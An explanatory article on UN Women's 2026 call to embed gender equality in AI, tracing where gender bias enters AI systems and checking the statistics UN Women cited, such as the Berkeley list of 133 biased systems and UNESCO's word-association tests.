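# UN Women's 2026 call to build gender equality into every stage of AI

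## What did UN Women ask for, and of whom?

In June 2026, UN Women, the United Nations (UN) body for gender equality, published a short text titled *AI is already rewriting reality for billions of people*. It called on governments, companies and researchers to build gender equality, and the rights and experiences of women and girls, into artificial intelligence (AI) at every stage of its development, use and governance. The text consists of six numbered points and a closing demand. It appeared two weeks before two international meetings in Geneva, the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance (6 and 7 July) and the AI for Good Global Summit (7 to 10 July).

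UN Women published the call on 22 June 2026. Carmo, in *AI is getting women wrong as gender bias persists, data reveals*, reported for the UN's news service that the warning came "on Monday", and a copy of the article, Global Issues' *AI is getting women wrong, the cost is growing* (2026), is dated Monday 22 June. The news agency Inter Press Service (IPS) ran the text of the call a day later as an opinion piece, *AI is Already Rewriting Reality for Billions of People* (2026). People often date the call to July because of Global Government Forum's *UN Women urges governments and developers to embed gender equality into AI* (2026), an article of 1 July on a news site for civil servants.

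The UN General Assembly, in which every member state has a vote, created UN Women in July 2010. According to *UN Women*, a page by CEB, the board of UN agency heads, the Assembly merged four older bodies into it: a development fund for women, a division for the advancement of women, the office of a special adviser on gender issues, and a research and training institute. The merger was meant to better coordinate the UN's work on gender equality. Governments steer the organisation. Under the founding resolution, which UN Women's *Governance* reproduces in part, the Assembly, the Economic and Social Council and the Commission on the Status of Women (where states negotiate standards on women's rights) guide its work on international norms. The Assembly, the Council and an Executive Board guide its practical programmes.

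UN Women can advise states and companies, publish research and convene meetings, but it cannot bind them to anything. Its future is also unsettled. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has proposed merging it with the UN Population Fund to cut costs, according to Health Policy Watch's *Controversy Over Merger Between UN Women and UNFPA Continues*. The British government replied in UK Parliament's *UN Population Fund and UN Women* (2026) that it had not seen enough evidence to justify the merger.

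### The six points and the demand

UN Women began with advertising. Generative AI, which produces text, images or video on request, is now routine in marketing. In the United Kingdom, 88 per cent of advertising and media agencies use it in some form, a figure Global Government Forum attributed to the Institute of Practitioners in Advertising. Only 51 per cent of marketers have a person test AI-made material before release. UN Women argued from this that decisions about who appears in an advertisement, and in what role, are now made very quickly and largely without human checks, so discriminatory software could deepen inequality.

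Most of UN Women's argument about AI systems themselves is in its second point, on bias. UN Women wrote that large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict and produce text and which run chatbots such as ChatGPT, consistently link women with home, family and children, and men with business, salary and career. When researchers gave models the opening of a sentence that stated a person's gender, about 20 per cent of the completions were sexist or misogynistic, and some described women as sex objects or as their husbands' property. Global Government Forum attributed that result to UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. A centre at Berkeley's Haas business school had also analysed 133 AI systems and found gender bias in 44 per cent of them, and both gender and racial bias in 26 per cent. UN Women had already used that study in an explainer of June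 2024, so it predates the models people were using when the 2026 text came out.

UN Women called these results a predictable pattern caused by unequal source material, not a glitch. It also criticized national policy. Of the 138 countries it assessed, 24 mentioned gender in a national AI strategy, and only 18 had substantive gender-responsive provisions. Gender-responsive policies or designs identify the different situations of women and men and act on them.

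On violence, the text relies on a UN Women survey of women human rights defenders, activists and journalists. Almost one in four had experienced online violence that involved AI. Twelve per cent said someone had shared personal images of them without consent, and more than a quarter had received unsolicited sexual advances in digital messages, though neither requires AI. Six per cent said someone had targeted them with deepfakes or manipulated images. A deepfake is an image, video or voice recording made or altered with AI to show a real person doing or saying something they did not. UN Women expected such abuse to grow as AI-made content became normal, because the same tools can produce both.

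Women make up 30 per cent of the global AI workforce, according to the International Labour Organization, and UN Women argued that a workforce so unlike the people it serves makes the other problems worse. UN Women also said that, outside the AI sector, the share of women whose jobs face a high risk of automation is almost double the share of men. It added that race, disability, income and geography compound the disadvantage.

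The last point is commercial and rests on a study by the Unstereotype Alliance, an advertising industry initiative that UN Women convenes. The study found that brands with inclusive advertising had short-term sales 3.46 per cent higher and long-term sales 16.26 per cent higher. They were also 62 per cent more likely to be a consumer's first choice and had 54 per cent more pricing power. The study is about the content of advertisements, regardless of whether people or AI made them. It gives a company a reason to care about stereotypes in AI-made advertising, but has little relevance to a bank that uses AI to score loan applications or a hospital that uses it in diagnosis.

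In its closing demand, UN Women asked those who develop, deploy and govern AI to build in gender equality "at every stage", and to take account of women's and girls' rights and experiences as they do so. It said AI can help to detect stereotypes, broaden representation and improve accessibility if people design it with safety in mind and use it deliberately. It said whether AI does so depends on decision-makers in governments and companies and the experts who research and develop AI, and on whether they draw on the knowledge of women and girls from diverse contexts and of the civil society organisations that work with them.

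The call is therefore addressed to almost everyone with influence over AI, and it does not divide the work among them. It includes no proposed law, no deadline, no test that an AI system would have to pass before release, and no body responsible for checking. Its one practical tool is the 3Cs, a playbook for marketers that the Unstereotype Alliance (2026) announced on the same day, 22 June, for the advertising industry's gathering in Cannes. Anyone can use the core framework for free, but the full version, with case studies and guidance, is for the alliance's more than 240 members. The playbook is meant to help marketers catch bias in generated material before publication. That is useful, but it does not change the model that produced the material.

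### Earlier and more detailed proposals

UN Women had published much more specific ideas two years earlier. *Placing Gender Equality at the Heart of the Global Digital Compact* (Molinier, 2024) addressed the governments then negotiating the Compact, a UN framework for cooperation on digital technology. Hélène Molinier, an adviser at UN Women, led the writing. She argued that self-regulation had failed: many companies ignored or underfunded work to make their products serve all groups equally, and no mechanism stopped developers from releasing systems before they were ready and safe. Developers seeking market dominance had a strong incentive to release early, she said, and the public suffered the consequences.

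The remedies that Molinier proposed, spread over several chapters of the paper, included:

- regulations that require internal and external evaluation and audits of AI, with assessments across the life cycle of its effects on gender equality;
- mandatory gender impact assessments and duties of due diligence for digital technologies more broadly;
- liability regimes for harms that AI causes;
- a prohibition on AI systems that fall short of baseline standards or of international human rights law;
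- access for people who want to probe AI models, and more money for independent research on discrimination;
- rules for data systems that take account of the social and historical context of the data, and a wider range of languages in AI training data;
- public bodies that help victims of algorithmic discrimination with legal services, investigations and routes to redress.

An impact assessment, in this context, is a documented check, before or during use, of whom a system may harm and how.

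A legislator could start drafting from that list, but not from the June 2026 text. The proposal to ban systems below a baseline does not define that baseline or name the authority that would enforce it. The paper's official standing is slightly ambiguous. It carries the usual notice that its views are its authors' own and do not necessarily represent UN Women, but UN Women presented the paper in its June 2024 explainer as the organisation's own position paper and a source of concrete recommendations.

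By January 2025, UN Women had shifted its emphasis to partnership. In a brief on gender-responsive AI, it said that states are responsible for governing and regulating AI, while companies should develop responsible practices, such as removing gender bias, promoting diversity and complying with legal standards. Its priorities were gender bias in AI systems, misinformation and technology-facilitated violence, the shortage of data broken down by gender, and the place of gender in AI policy. It wanted to partner with the private sector to help more women lead in AI design and policy, support women entrepreneurs who adopt AI, close the gap in women's access to digital tools, and work on AI rules that take gender into account. It also invited businesses to try its prototype AI assistant, which gives advice on gender equality at work.

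Audits, liability and bans do not appear in that brief or in the June 2026 text. The most likely explanation is that the texts had different audiences. Molinier was writing for negotiators who could have put such measures into an international agreement, while the 2025 brief was an invitation to companies. The 2026 text had to suit both groups and the press. But a government that read only the 2026 text would not learn which older proposals UN Women still wanted.

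### The AI lifecycle and the basic terms

"Every stage" has a fairly precise meaning, because governments have already agreed on what the stages are. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, defines them in its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019, revised 2024). An AI system's lifecycle typically includes planning and design, collecting and processing data, building a model or adapting an existing one, testing, release, operation with monitoring, and retirement. The phases often repeat and need not happen in that order. UNESCO's member states adopted a broader definition in November 2021. It starts with research and also includes maintenance, trade, financing and dismantling a system after use, so investors and resellers count as participants along with engineers.

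UN Women lists governance alongside development and deployment, but governance applies at every phase, and neither definition treats it as a phase of its own. A rule may restrict what data a developer can collect, require a test before release, oblige an operator to report harm, or force a system out of use. The OECD takes this approach in its section on accountability, which asks those involved to manage risks, including harmful bias, at each phase according to their role and ability to act. Like the UNESCO text, the OECD framework is non-binding, so no court or regulator can enforce it.

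The early stages of building a large language model center on training data, the material the model learns from. This is a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet, which developers filter to remove duplicates and harmful passages. In the first and longest part of training, the model repeatedly predicts missing or following words in this text, and the training software slightly adjusts the model's numerical settings after each error. After weeks or months, the result is a base model. It can plausibly continue almost any passage, but developers have not yet adapted it to follow instructions or behave as an assistant.

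Further training does that, often with human feedback. People rate the model's answers, and the developer uses the ratings to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. The developer then typically adds filters and a chat interface, tests the product, releases it and watches how it performs. A base model and the assistant built from it can behave quite differently, so a finding of sexism in one does not necessarily hold for the other.

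Different organisations may do different parts of this work. For example, one company trains a model, another uses it to build a recruitment tool, and an employer buys the tool. The employer can check whom the tool recommends but has no say over the text the model learned from. The model's developer controls the training but may never see the job applicants. The OECD's phrase about role and ability to act is an attempt to address this. UN Women's text has no equivalent, so each company could read "every stage" as a request to one of the others.

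Gender bias is a systematic difference in how a system treats or portrays people because of their gender. UN Women writes about it almost entirely as a disadvantage to women, but a system that treated men worse would also fit the definition. UN Women's 2024 explainer gives an example involving portrayal. Beyza Doğuç, an artist from Ankara, was researching a novel and asked a generative AI system for a story about a doctor and a nurse. It made the doctor a man and the nurse a woman, and kept to stereotypical roles through further prompts. When she asked why, it cited its training data and word embedding, which represents words as numbers that reflect their meaning and their association with other words. If texts pair nurses with women often enough, the numbers reflect that association. The mechanism is real, but a system's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence because it is also generated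 text. A single story also can't establish a systematic difference, which would require repeating the request many times and counting the results.

### A policy gap or a design flaw?

Jayathma Wickramanayake, UN Women's lead on digital technologies, gave the fullest account of why the organisation regards such bias as a matter for governments. She told Carmo that models learn it from decades of writing in a world that associated women with home and family and men with business and career. C-Fam, an American advocacy group critical of the campaign, quoted her as saying that the models "actually pulled it from us". She described the problem as "a real policy gap that was left wide open", rather than a design flaw or a bug that the next update would fix. She called it "a choice that we make over and over", in training data, in design rooms and in policy documents that leave out half the population.

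Nobody now alive chose how most writers of past decades described women, but people can intervene between those texts and the finished product. Developers decide which texts to keep, which answers to reward in later training, and which test results would delay a release, and governments decide whether to require any of this. On this reading, the bias is inherited, but leaving it in place is a decision. The strength of the argument depends on whether those interventions work and what they cost.

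She denied that bias was a design flaw, but the UN Women text she was promoting described it as both a design problem and a policy problem. The text is more accurate, because a policy on AI bias can only succeed by changing how people design or use a system. The count of national strategies is also a rough measure of the gap she had in mind, because strategies are usually non-binding. A government can mention gender in its strategy without changing any AI system, while another can leave gender out of its strategy but have a discrimination law that applies to employers who use AI.

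## Where in an AI system's life can gender bias enter?

Wickramanayake traced the bias in AI models to decades of writing about women and men. People can also introduce bias when they choose what a system should predict, whom to collect data about, how to test it and where to use it. The source matters because a remedy for one kind of bias often does nothing for another.

*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) describes two invented cases of gender bias. In the first, a medical researcher trains a model on hospital records to detect heart attacks. It misses more heart attacks in women than in men, so she adds records of more women who had heart attacks, and the retrained model does better. In the second, her colleague trains a model to pick laboratory technicians, using earlier candidates' CVs and the ratings people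 gave them. It rarely recommends women, and adding more women to the data doesn't change that. More data helped the heart-attack model because it had too few examples of women. The hiring model had learned from people who rated women lower, and the added ratings had the same bias.

Suresh and Guttag, computer scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, sort bias into seven types by the stage at which it arises. Historical, representation and measurement bias enter with the data. Aggregation, learning and evaluation bias enter as developers build and test a model, and deployment bias enters when people use it. A system can have several types at once. Suresh and Guttag use "bias" to mean a source of harm, and gender bias is one possible result.

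### Choosing what to predict

Developers rarely have data on what their customer cares about. An employer wants good technicians, but no database records who would have been good at a job they never got. Developers therefore choose a label, a recorded stand-in for the real target that the model learns to predict, such as a supervisor's rating, a credit score or a grade average. Measurement bias arises when the label is a poor substitute for the target, or a worse one for some groups than for others.

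Medical models often use a doctor's diagnosis as the label for whether a patient has a condition. In an earlier version of their framework, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) pointed out that doctors are more likely to misdiagnose women, or to miss the condition, when self-reported pain is a symptom. A model that learns from those diagnoses will tend to miss the same women. The developer may not notice, because test data often come from the same records, in which a missed condition counts as no condition.

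### Data that leave women out

Representation bias arises when the data include too few people from some group and the model then works poorly for them. This can happen because the developer collected data in one population and the customer uses the model in another, or because the collection method reaches some people more easily than others. Even a sample that perfectly matches the population can include too few people from a small group. If pregnant people make up 5 per cent of the adults in a medical dataset, the model has little data from which to learn about pregnancy.

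Data collection often misses women. *The Gender Data Foundations of Responsible and Equitable AI* (Springer and Fu, 2025), a report for the data advocacy organisation Data2X, describes how this happens. Household surveys often record only the answers of the head of the household, who is usually a man. Agricultural data tend to treat the man as the farmer. In the United States, no rule required medical trials to include women until 1993, and most research on mice still uses only males. Genevieve Smith and Ishita Rustagi, of the Berkeley centre whose count of biased systems UN Women cited, wrote in the social-change magazine SSIR in 2021 that some 300 million fewer women than men used the internet on a mobile phone. Women therefore generate less of the data that companies collect from apps.

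Official statistics have similar gaps. Springer and Fu report that, as of 2023, only 30 per cent of countries published gender-relevant data, and nearly half of those datasets did not separate women from men. Only 42 per cent of the data needed to track the gender indicators of the UN's Sustainable Development Goals existed. Data quality is part of the problem. *Closing the Gap* (2025), from IFC, the World Bank Group's private-sector arm, counted 429 indicators of women's economic opportunities in 20 datasets, but found that inconsistent methods, irregular series and limited breakdowns prevented reliable comparison between countries. The World Bank's *From data gaps to action* lists informal work, digital access and supply chains among the largest remaining gaps.

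These gaps are only indirectly linked to any particular AI product, because companies seldom train hiring tools or chatbots on national statistics. Missing statistics matter more for systems that governments and aid agencies build for farming, health or credit. They also make bias harder to detect, because nobody can compare a system's results for women and men without knowing each person's gender.

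### Records of past discrimination

Complete, accurate data can still cause harm because they describe an unequal world. Suresh and Guttag call this historical bias. Their main example is word embeddings, the numerical representations of words that came up in Doğuç's story of the doctor and the nurse. Researchers who trained embeddings on text from different decades found that each set reflected the stereotypes of its decade. This supports Wickramanayake's account of where the bias comes from.

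The same process affects credit records. Lenders once used sex and marital status to decide who was creditworthy. Smith and Rustagi wrote that by the time lenders adopted more neutral criteria, women had already suffered from the discrimination and had shorter financial histories. A model trained on past credit limits will learn the pattern of lower limits for women.

Deciding what to do about historical bias takes more than better measurement. In 2018, women led 5 per cent of the 500 largest American companies. Suresh and Guttag asked whether an image search for "CEO" should show women 5 per cent of the time. That would be accurate but would reinforce the idea that chief executives are men. Google had already changed its results to show more women. Suresh and Guttag thought the people affected should have a say in such decisions, even if the outcome departs from the data.

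### Proxies that stand in for gender

Deleting gender from the data often fails to prevent bias because a model can use other information correlated with gender as a proxy, or substitute. On a CV, a first name, a women's college or a gap in employment may indicate a person's gender nearly as well as the deleted column.

Gild, a company that ranked candidates for programming jobs, used a proxy that nobody chose for its connection with gender. Besides CVs, it used "social data", which included the time candidates spent sharing and developing code on sites such as GitHub, and treated this activity as a sign of how much they contributed to the programming community. But women do more unpaid care work and so have less free time to spend on such sites, and some women who do take part use male identities to avoid harassment. Smith and Rustagi concluded that the system ranked women systematically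 lower than men, but they gave no figures for the size of the effect.

Amazon had the same problem with an experimental hiring tool. According to Springer and Fu, the company removed gender from the data but could not stop the tool from ranking women's applications lower, and it abandoned the project. Customers' 2019 complaints about the Apple Card are weaker evidence. Husbands reported credit limits ten times higher than their wives', according to Springer and Fu, or 20 times higher, according to Smith and Rustagi. Comparing the limits of a few couples can't show whether gender, or a proxy for it, caused the difference.

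Springer and Fu also describe a World Bank lending project in Ethiopia where changing one input made a measurable difference. Lenders there usually ask for collateral, which many women do not own or control. The project instead tried a 45-question psychometric test, with software that predicted each applicant's risk of default. Women who took the test were more than twice as likely to receive a loan as women who offered collateral. Their businesses were also less likely to fail during the COVID-19 pandemic, although the project did not assess profits.

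Deleting gender from the data also leaves developers unable to check whether the system treats women and men differently. Yet some legal protections and fairness methods call for its removal. Springer and Fu regard this as an unresolved dilemma.

### Training that favours the majority

Training usually reduces a model's average error over all the examples. Suppose that 80 per cent of the examples are men and 20 per cent are women. Then:

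average error = 0.8 × error for men + 0.2 × error for women

If men make up 80% of the training data, cutting the error for men by one percentage point lowers the average error by 0.8 points, while the same improvement for women lowers it by only 0.2. When the model cannot do both, training will favour men, even if no one intended it. Suresh and Guttag use the term "learning bias" for training choices that widen a gap between groups. Other technical choices have the same effect. Some privacy methods limit how much the model can learn from any individual, which weakens the influence of uncommon cases. Compressing a model to run on cheaper hardware tends to preserve what it learned about common cases at the expense of rare ones.

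Aggregation bias can arise even when the data include equal numbers of women and men. It occurs when developers use one model for groups in which the same measurement has different meanings. For example, doctors use the HbA1c blood test to diagnose and monitor diabetes, and Suresh and Guttag cite research suggesting that HbA1c levels differ in complex ways between ethnic groups and between women and men. A single model may therefore suit no one well. A model that ignores gender could then be worse for women than one that takes it into account, whereas most people expect the opposite in hiring.

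### Tests that hide group differences

Developers normally test a finished model on examples they kept out of the training data. Evaluation bias arises when those examples do not represent the people the system will be used on, or when the chosen score hides differences between them.

In a test set of 1,000 people, 80 per cent of them men, a model might be right for 98 per cent of the men and 83 per cent of the women.

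| Test set | Men correct | Women correct | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 men, 200 women | 784 (98%) | 166 (83%) | 950 of 1,000 (95%) |
| 500 men, 500 women | 490 (98%) | 415 (83%) | 905 of 1,000 (90.5%) |

The model is the same in both rows, and its overall accuracy falls by 4.5 points only because the balanced set gives women more weight. In the original set, women are a fifth of the people but account for 34 of the 50 errors. A developer who saw only the figure of 95 per cent would have no reason to suspect this. The balanced figure is a better guide to performance in a mixed population, but the gap between women and men still appears only when their results are reported separately.

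A misleading score can also affect which improvements a developer makes later. Suppose the developer has time to raise accuracy from 98 to 99 per cent for men or from 83 to 86 per cent for women, but not both. On the original test set, the improvement for men adds 0.8 points to overall accuracy and the one for women adds 0.6, so the developer would choose the improvement for men. On the balanced set, the improvement for women adds more, at 1.5 points compared with 0.5 for men.

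Real medical software has had this problem. Springer and Fu cite University College London research on models that predict liver disease. The models' reported accuracy was high, but when researchers separated the results by sex, they found that the models missed the disease in women at nearly twice the rate in men.

### Gender Shades and what followed

The best-known test of this kind involved software that classifies a face as female or male. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) first examined two image collections that researchers used to test such software. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 per cent of one, IJB-A, and 86.2 per cent of the other, Adience, while darker-skinned women made up only 4.4 and 7.4 per cent. A product could have misclassified every darker-skinned woman in IJB-A and still achieved over 95 per cent accuracy.

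They then built a more balanced collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries have many women in parliament, and skin colour differs greatly between the African and Nordic members. Women made up 44.6 per cent of the collection, and darker-skinned people 46.4 per cent. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and the researchers split the scale into a lighter and a darker half. In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The table gives the percentage of faces that each product misclassified.

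| Product | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

Results by gender alone, or by skin colour alone, would have understated the problem. Darker-skinned women were 21.3 per cent of the people in the collection but accounted for more than 60 per cent of each product's errors. The South African portraits were consistent in quality and included people of many skin types, yet Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8 per cent of the darker-skinned women in them and nobody else. Poor photographs were therefore not the main reason for the disparity. The cause remained uncertain because the companies had not described their training data. Buolamwini and Gebru thought that skin colour might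 go together with facial features, or ways of presenting gender, that were rare in those data.

The researchers sent their results to the companies in December 2017 and published them with the companies' names in February 2018. All three companies released new versions within seven months. In a second test in August 2018, the error rate for darker-skinned women was 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points lower, depending on the company. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups shrank from 20.8 points to 1.5 at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. IBM had reported an error rate of 3.46 per cent for darker-skinned women, compared with 16.97 per cent in the second test, but it had counted only results with a confidence score above 99 per cent.

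Publicity had a clear but narrow effect. In August 2018 Amazon, whose product was not in the first test, still misclassified 31.4 per cent of darker-skinned women, and Kairos, also not in that test, misclassified 22.5 per cent. Neither misclassified any lighter-skinned men. *Saving Face* (2020) found that Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest gaps between groups in gender classification, the task on which researchers had publicly tested them, so companies may fix only what outsiders measure. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, and often most common for African American women.

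In June 2020, during racial justice protests in the United States, IBM left the facial recognition market. Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to the police until Congress passed a law on the technology. The 2017 error rates therefore apply to versions that the companies have long since replaced or withdrawn.

### Use in the wrong setting, and feedback

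Deployment bias arises when people use a system for a task its developers did not build and test it for. Suresh and Guttag's example is software that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. American courts have also used such estimates to help decide the length of sentences, although a prediction of future crime does not measure how much punishment an offence deserves.

A similar case could involve gender. Suppose a hospital tests a model for detecting heart attacks as a second opinion, with a doctor examining every patient. The model misses more heart attacks in women than in men, but the doctors catch most of those it misses. Managers later use the same model to decide which patients see a doctor at all. Its error rates have not changed, but doctors no longer examine the women whose heart attacks it misses.

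An AI system's outputs can also shape the data for the next system. In a hypothetical case from Springer and Fu, a hiring model ranks men with unbroken careers above equally qualified women who took parental leave. The company promotes fewer women into management, and the next model learns from a workforce with even fewer women managers. The new data contain little that could correct the mistake, because the company never finds out how well the women it rejected would have done.

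Bias can also enter through translation software, a more familiar route. Smith and Rustagi noted that it has turned "the doctor" into the masculine *el doctor* in Spanish and "the nurse" into the feminine *la enfermera*. When people publish these translations online, they add to the text that later systems learn from. The mechanism is plausible, but neither pair of researchers measured how much bias it adds in practice.

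### What language models learn, and what later training changes

A large language model first learns the associations in its training text, which is historical bias on a very large scale. Further training then changes how the model uses those associations. *SPAGBias* (2026) tested which gender models linked with different places. The base model Llama3-8b linked every place strongly with men. The version trained to follow instructions shifted towards women for some places but was still far from neutral.

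Training with human feedback can also add bias. Because people cannot rate every answer, developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to imitate the ratings, and use its scores to steer the language model. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) compared five strong reward models trained on partly overlapping collections of ratings and found that they did not all favour the same gender. The bias therefore probably came largely from individual training runs rather than from a preference shared across the ratings. If so, choosing raters more carefully would not be enough to remove it.

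Further training can also lead a model to over-represent women. Gadhia (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, studied OLMo 3, a family of models whose developers publish each training stage. Gadhia had every version write stories about invented people with a given occupation and education. When the profile left gender open, each successive stage made the model more likely to write the person as a woman. Women were over-represented in the stories compared with the American workforce, except in occupations that men heavily dominate. Whether that is a fault depends on whether stories ought to match the workforce, the same question that the search for "CEO" raised. A second result is harder to defend, because when the profile stated a gender, later training made the stories about men more varied, but the stories about women showed no significant gain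 in variety after the last two stages.

Later training can hide a stereotype without removing it. Psychologists distinguish explicit bias, which people express openly, from implicit bias, which appears in the associations they make. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) applied this distinction to two small Llama 3.2 models. As training to behave acceptably continued, the models' explicit bias declined, nearly to zero in the larger one, while their implicit bias stayed about the same. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) found that instruction training reduced bias somewhat, but that the remaining bias closely tracked the base model's. Earlier research reviewed in *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) found that as models grew larger, their explicit bias fell and their implicit bias rose.

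Work on race suggests one possible reason. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) found in *Aligned but Blind* that models trained to avoid bias were less likely to represent race internally when a text was ambiguous. The safeguards from that training then probably failed to activate, and implicit bias increased. Making the models more aware of race reduced that bias. The researchers did not test gender, but deleting gender from hiring data fails in a similar way, since ignoring a characteristic does not remove its influence.

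This makes language models hard to test. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025), most models changed the pronouns they chose when the prompt drew attention to gender. Among the five reward models, the one that showed the least bias on one gender test had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes on another. A developer's result from a single test may therefore reflect the choice of test as much as the model's behaviour.

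### What a later stage can and cannot repair

Suresh and Guttag describe the whole process as a chain of mathematical functions. The function *s* selects the people included in the data. Two more, *r* and *t*, turn their real characteristics and outcomes into recorded inputs and labels. Training produces *f*, which predicts the labels from the inputs. An evaluation function *k* scores the predictions, and *h* is the final decision a person or institution makes using them.

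A fix has to change the function where the problem arose. Collecting more data changes *s*, which helped the heart-attack model but could not help the hiring model, because the new candidates went through the same unfair rating process, *t*. Better labels would not have helped the heart-attack model, which had too few examples of women. Historical bias is a partial exception, because developers can deliberately select data that is less unequal than the world it came from.

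Later adjustments also cannot restore information that earlier stages lost. An employer who buys the hiring tool could, where the law permits, interview more women by lowering the score they need. But if the raters undervalued some women more than others, the tool would still rank the women in the wrong order, and the employer would have no data to correct the order. Sometimes it is sensible not to use a system at all, an option Suresh and Guttag include among the possible responses.

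Deployment bias, by contrast, is hard to test for before release, because *h* may not exist yet and the developer can only guess how a particular court, bank or hospital will act on the predictions. Even a careful test by the developer would not have covered the hospital that used a tool meant for second opinions to decide who sees a doctor. The hospital could discover the harm only by following up the patients it sent home and comparing the women with the men.

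## Do the figures UN Women cited show what it says?

UN Women took its figures on bias and marketing from five sources: a list of biased AI systems compiled at Berkeley, a UNESCO study of language models, two surveys of the advertising industry, and a study of advertising and sales. Most of their findings were narrower than the claims in the 2026 text.

### The 133 systems

UN Women's statement that 44 per cent of 133 AI systems showed gender bias refers to systems already known to be biased. In their 2021 article in SSIR, Smith and Rustagi wrote that they had analysed "around 133 biased systems" dating from 1988 onwards. Of these, 59 showed gender bias, and 34 showed both gender and racial bias. The 44 per cent is therefore the share of known biased systems whose bias involved gender, although most readers of UN Women's statement would assume that researchers had picked 133 systems, tested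 each one and found gender bias in nearly half.

The list is *Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, a public spreadsheet from the Berkeley Haas Center for Equity, Gender and Leadership. Rustagi and Smith compiled it to show business leaders how AI can go wrong. They drew on journal articles, investigative journalism and other published material, and invited readers to send in more examples. They included only systems whose outputs were wrong or discriminatory for certain groups of people. This is a sensible way to collect warnings, but it can't show how common bias is, because it leaves out systems that treated everyone equally well. Similarly, if police records covered 133 road accidents and 44 per cent involved alcohol, that wouldn't mean 44 per cent of all drivers were drunk.

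The share of all AI systems with gender bias can't be calculated because nobody knows how many AI systems exist. The table shows how much the share depends on that total. The middle column counts only the 59 documented cases. The last column assumes that every system missing from the list also had gender bias.

| AI systems in existence | 59 documented cases as a share | Share if all unlisted systems were also biased |
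|---|---|---|
| 133 | 44.4% | 44.4% |
| 1,000 | 5.9% | 92.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.59% | 99.3% |

Neither column is an estimate of the true rate. Most systems have never had a public test for gender bias, so the rate could be far above 0.59 per cent. It could even be 44 per cent, but the list can't show what it is.

Other percentages in the same article are unreliable. Smith and Rustagi wrote that, of the 59 systems with gender bias, 61.5 per cent allocated resources, information or opportunities unfairly. But 36 out of 59 is 61.0 per cent and 37 is 62.7 per cent, so no whole number of systems gives 61.5 per cent. All six of their percentages for the effects of bias fit a total of 117 systems, so they probably used a larger group, which may have included systems with no gender bias. UN Women did not repeat those percentages.

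### From biased systems to generative AI

By June 2024, UN Women had dropped the word "biased". Its explainer *Artificial Intelligence and gender equality*, which also told Doğuç's story, said only that the Berkeley centre had "analysed 133 AI systems across different industries". In March 2026, Donzel (2026) put the misreading in the headline *44% of AIs contain gender bias* and called the five-year-old study recent.

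The Unstereotype Alliance then applied the figure to a different technology, generative AI. The introduction to its guide for marketers, *The 3Cs Playbook* (2026), cited the 133 systems as evidence that generative AI was "already reinforcing bias at scale", with a footnote to the 2021 article. Smith and Rustagi published that article more than a year before ChatGPT was released, and their examples were mainly hiring software, credit scoring, voice recognition, facial analysis and translation, which few marketers use to make advertisements.

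The Alliance had more relevant evidence a few pages later. In 2023 the news site Rest of World examined 3,000 pictures from the image generator Midjourney, and 99 of the 100 for "an Indian person" showed a man. The Alliance also compared headshots of nurses from the 2025 and 2026 versions of a Google image tool, and credited the newer version's better results to more inclusive training data. One comparison is weak evidence of improvement, but if a product can change that much in a year, a list of systems from 2021 is a poor guide to what marketers use now.

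UN Women's text of 22 June returned to the broader term "AI systems" but kept the misreading. UN News (2026) cited the figure as evidence that the problem was widespread. A week later, Business Standard's *AI's Missing Inclusivity* (2026) described "a UN Women study of 133 generative AI systems", which was wrong about both the author and the technology. On 1 July, Global Government Forum correctly credited the Berkeley centre, but it also described the 133 as AI systems that researchers had analysed, without mentioning that all of them were known to be biased.

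### UNESCO's word-association test

UN Women's two claims about large language models come from *Challenging Systematic Prejudices* (2024), a study by UNESCO and the International Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence (IRCAI), an institute in Slovenia that works under UNESCO's auspices. According to a summary by the UK National Commission for UNESCO, the researchers examined which words OpenAI's GPT-2 and ChatGPT and Meta's Llama 2 associated with each gender, how favourably the models wrote about women and men, and how varied their texts were. The Star's *International Women's Day* (2024) reported UNESCO's conclusion that each model showed "unequivocal evidence of prejudice against women".

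The first claim, that language models consistently link women with home and men with business, is based on a test of another OpenAI model, Ada-002. This model produces embeddings, which developers use mainly to search and sort documents, and does not write text.

Tests of this kind usually start with lists of typical women's and men's names, and two lists of words, such as career words and family words. The model turns every name and word into a long row of numbers, and the researchers measure how similar the rows are. Each name then gets a score:

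score = average similarity to career words − average similarity to family words

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the men's names average 0.03 and the women's names average −0.02. The gap of 0.05 means that the model places men's names closer to careers and women's names closer to family. To see whether the gap could be due to chance, the researchers shuffle the names between the two groups thousands of times and count how often a random split produces a gap at least as large. If this is very rare, they call the result statistically significant.

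UNESCO found a significant gender association for career and family in Ada-002. It also tested whether the model linked men more closely with science subjects, an equally familiar stereotype, and found no significant association. UN Women reported only the first result. The second doesn't prove that the model lacked that bias, since short word lists can miss a weak association. Even so, "consistently" is hard to defend when one model showed one of two stereotypes. The older research on embeddings from different decades would have given UN Women firmer support.

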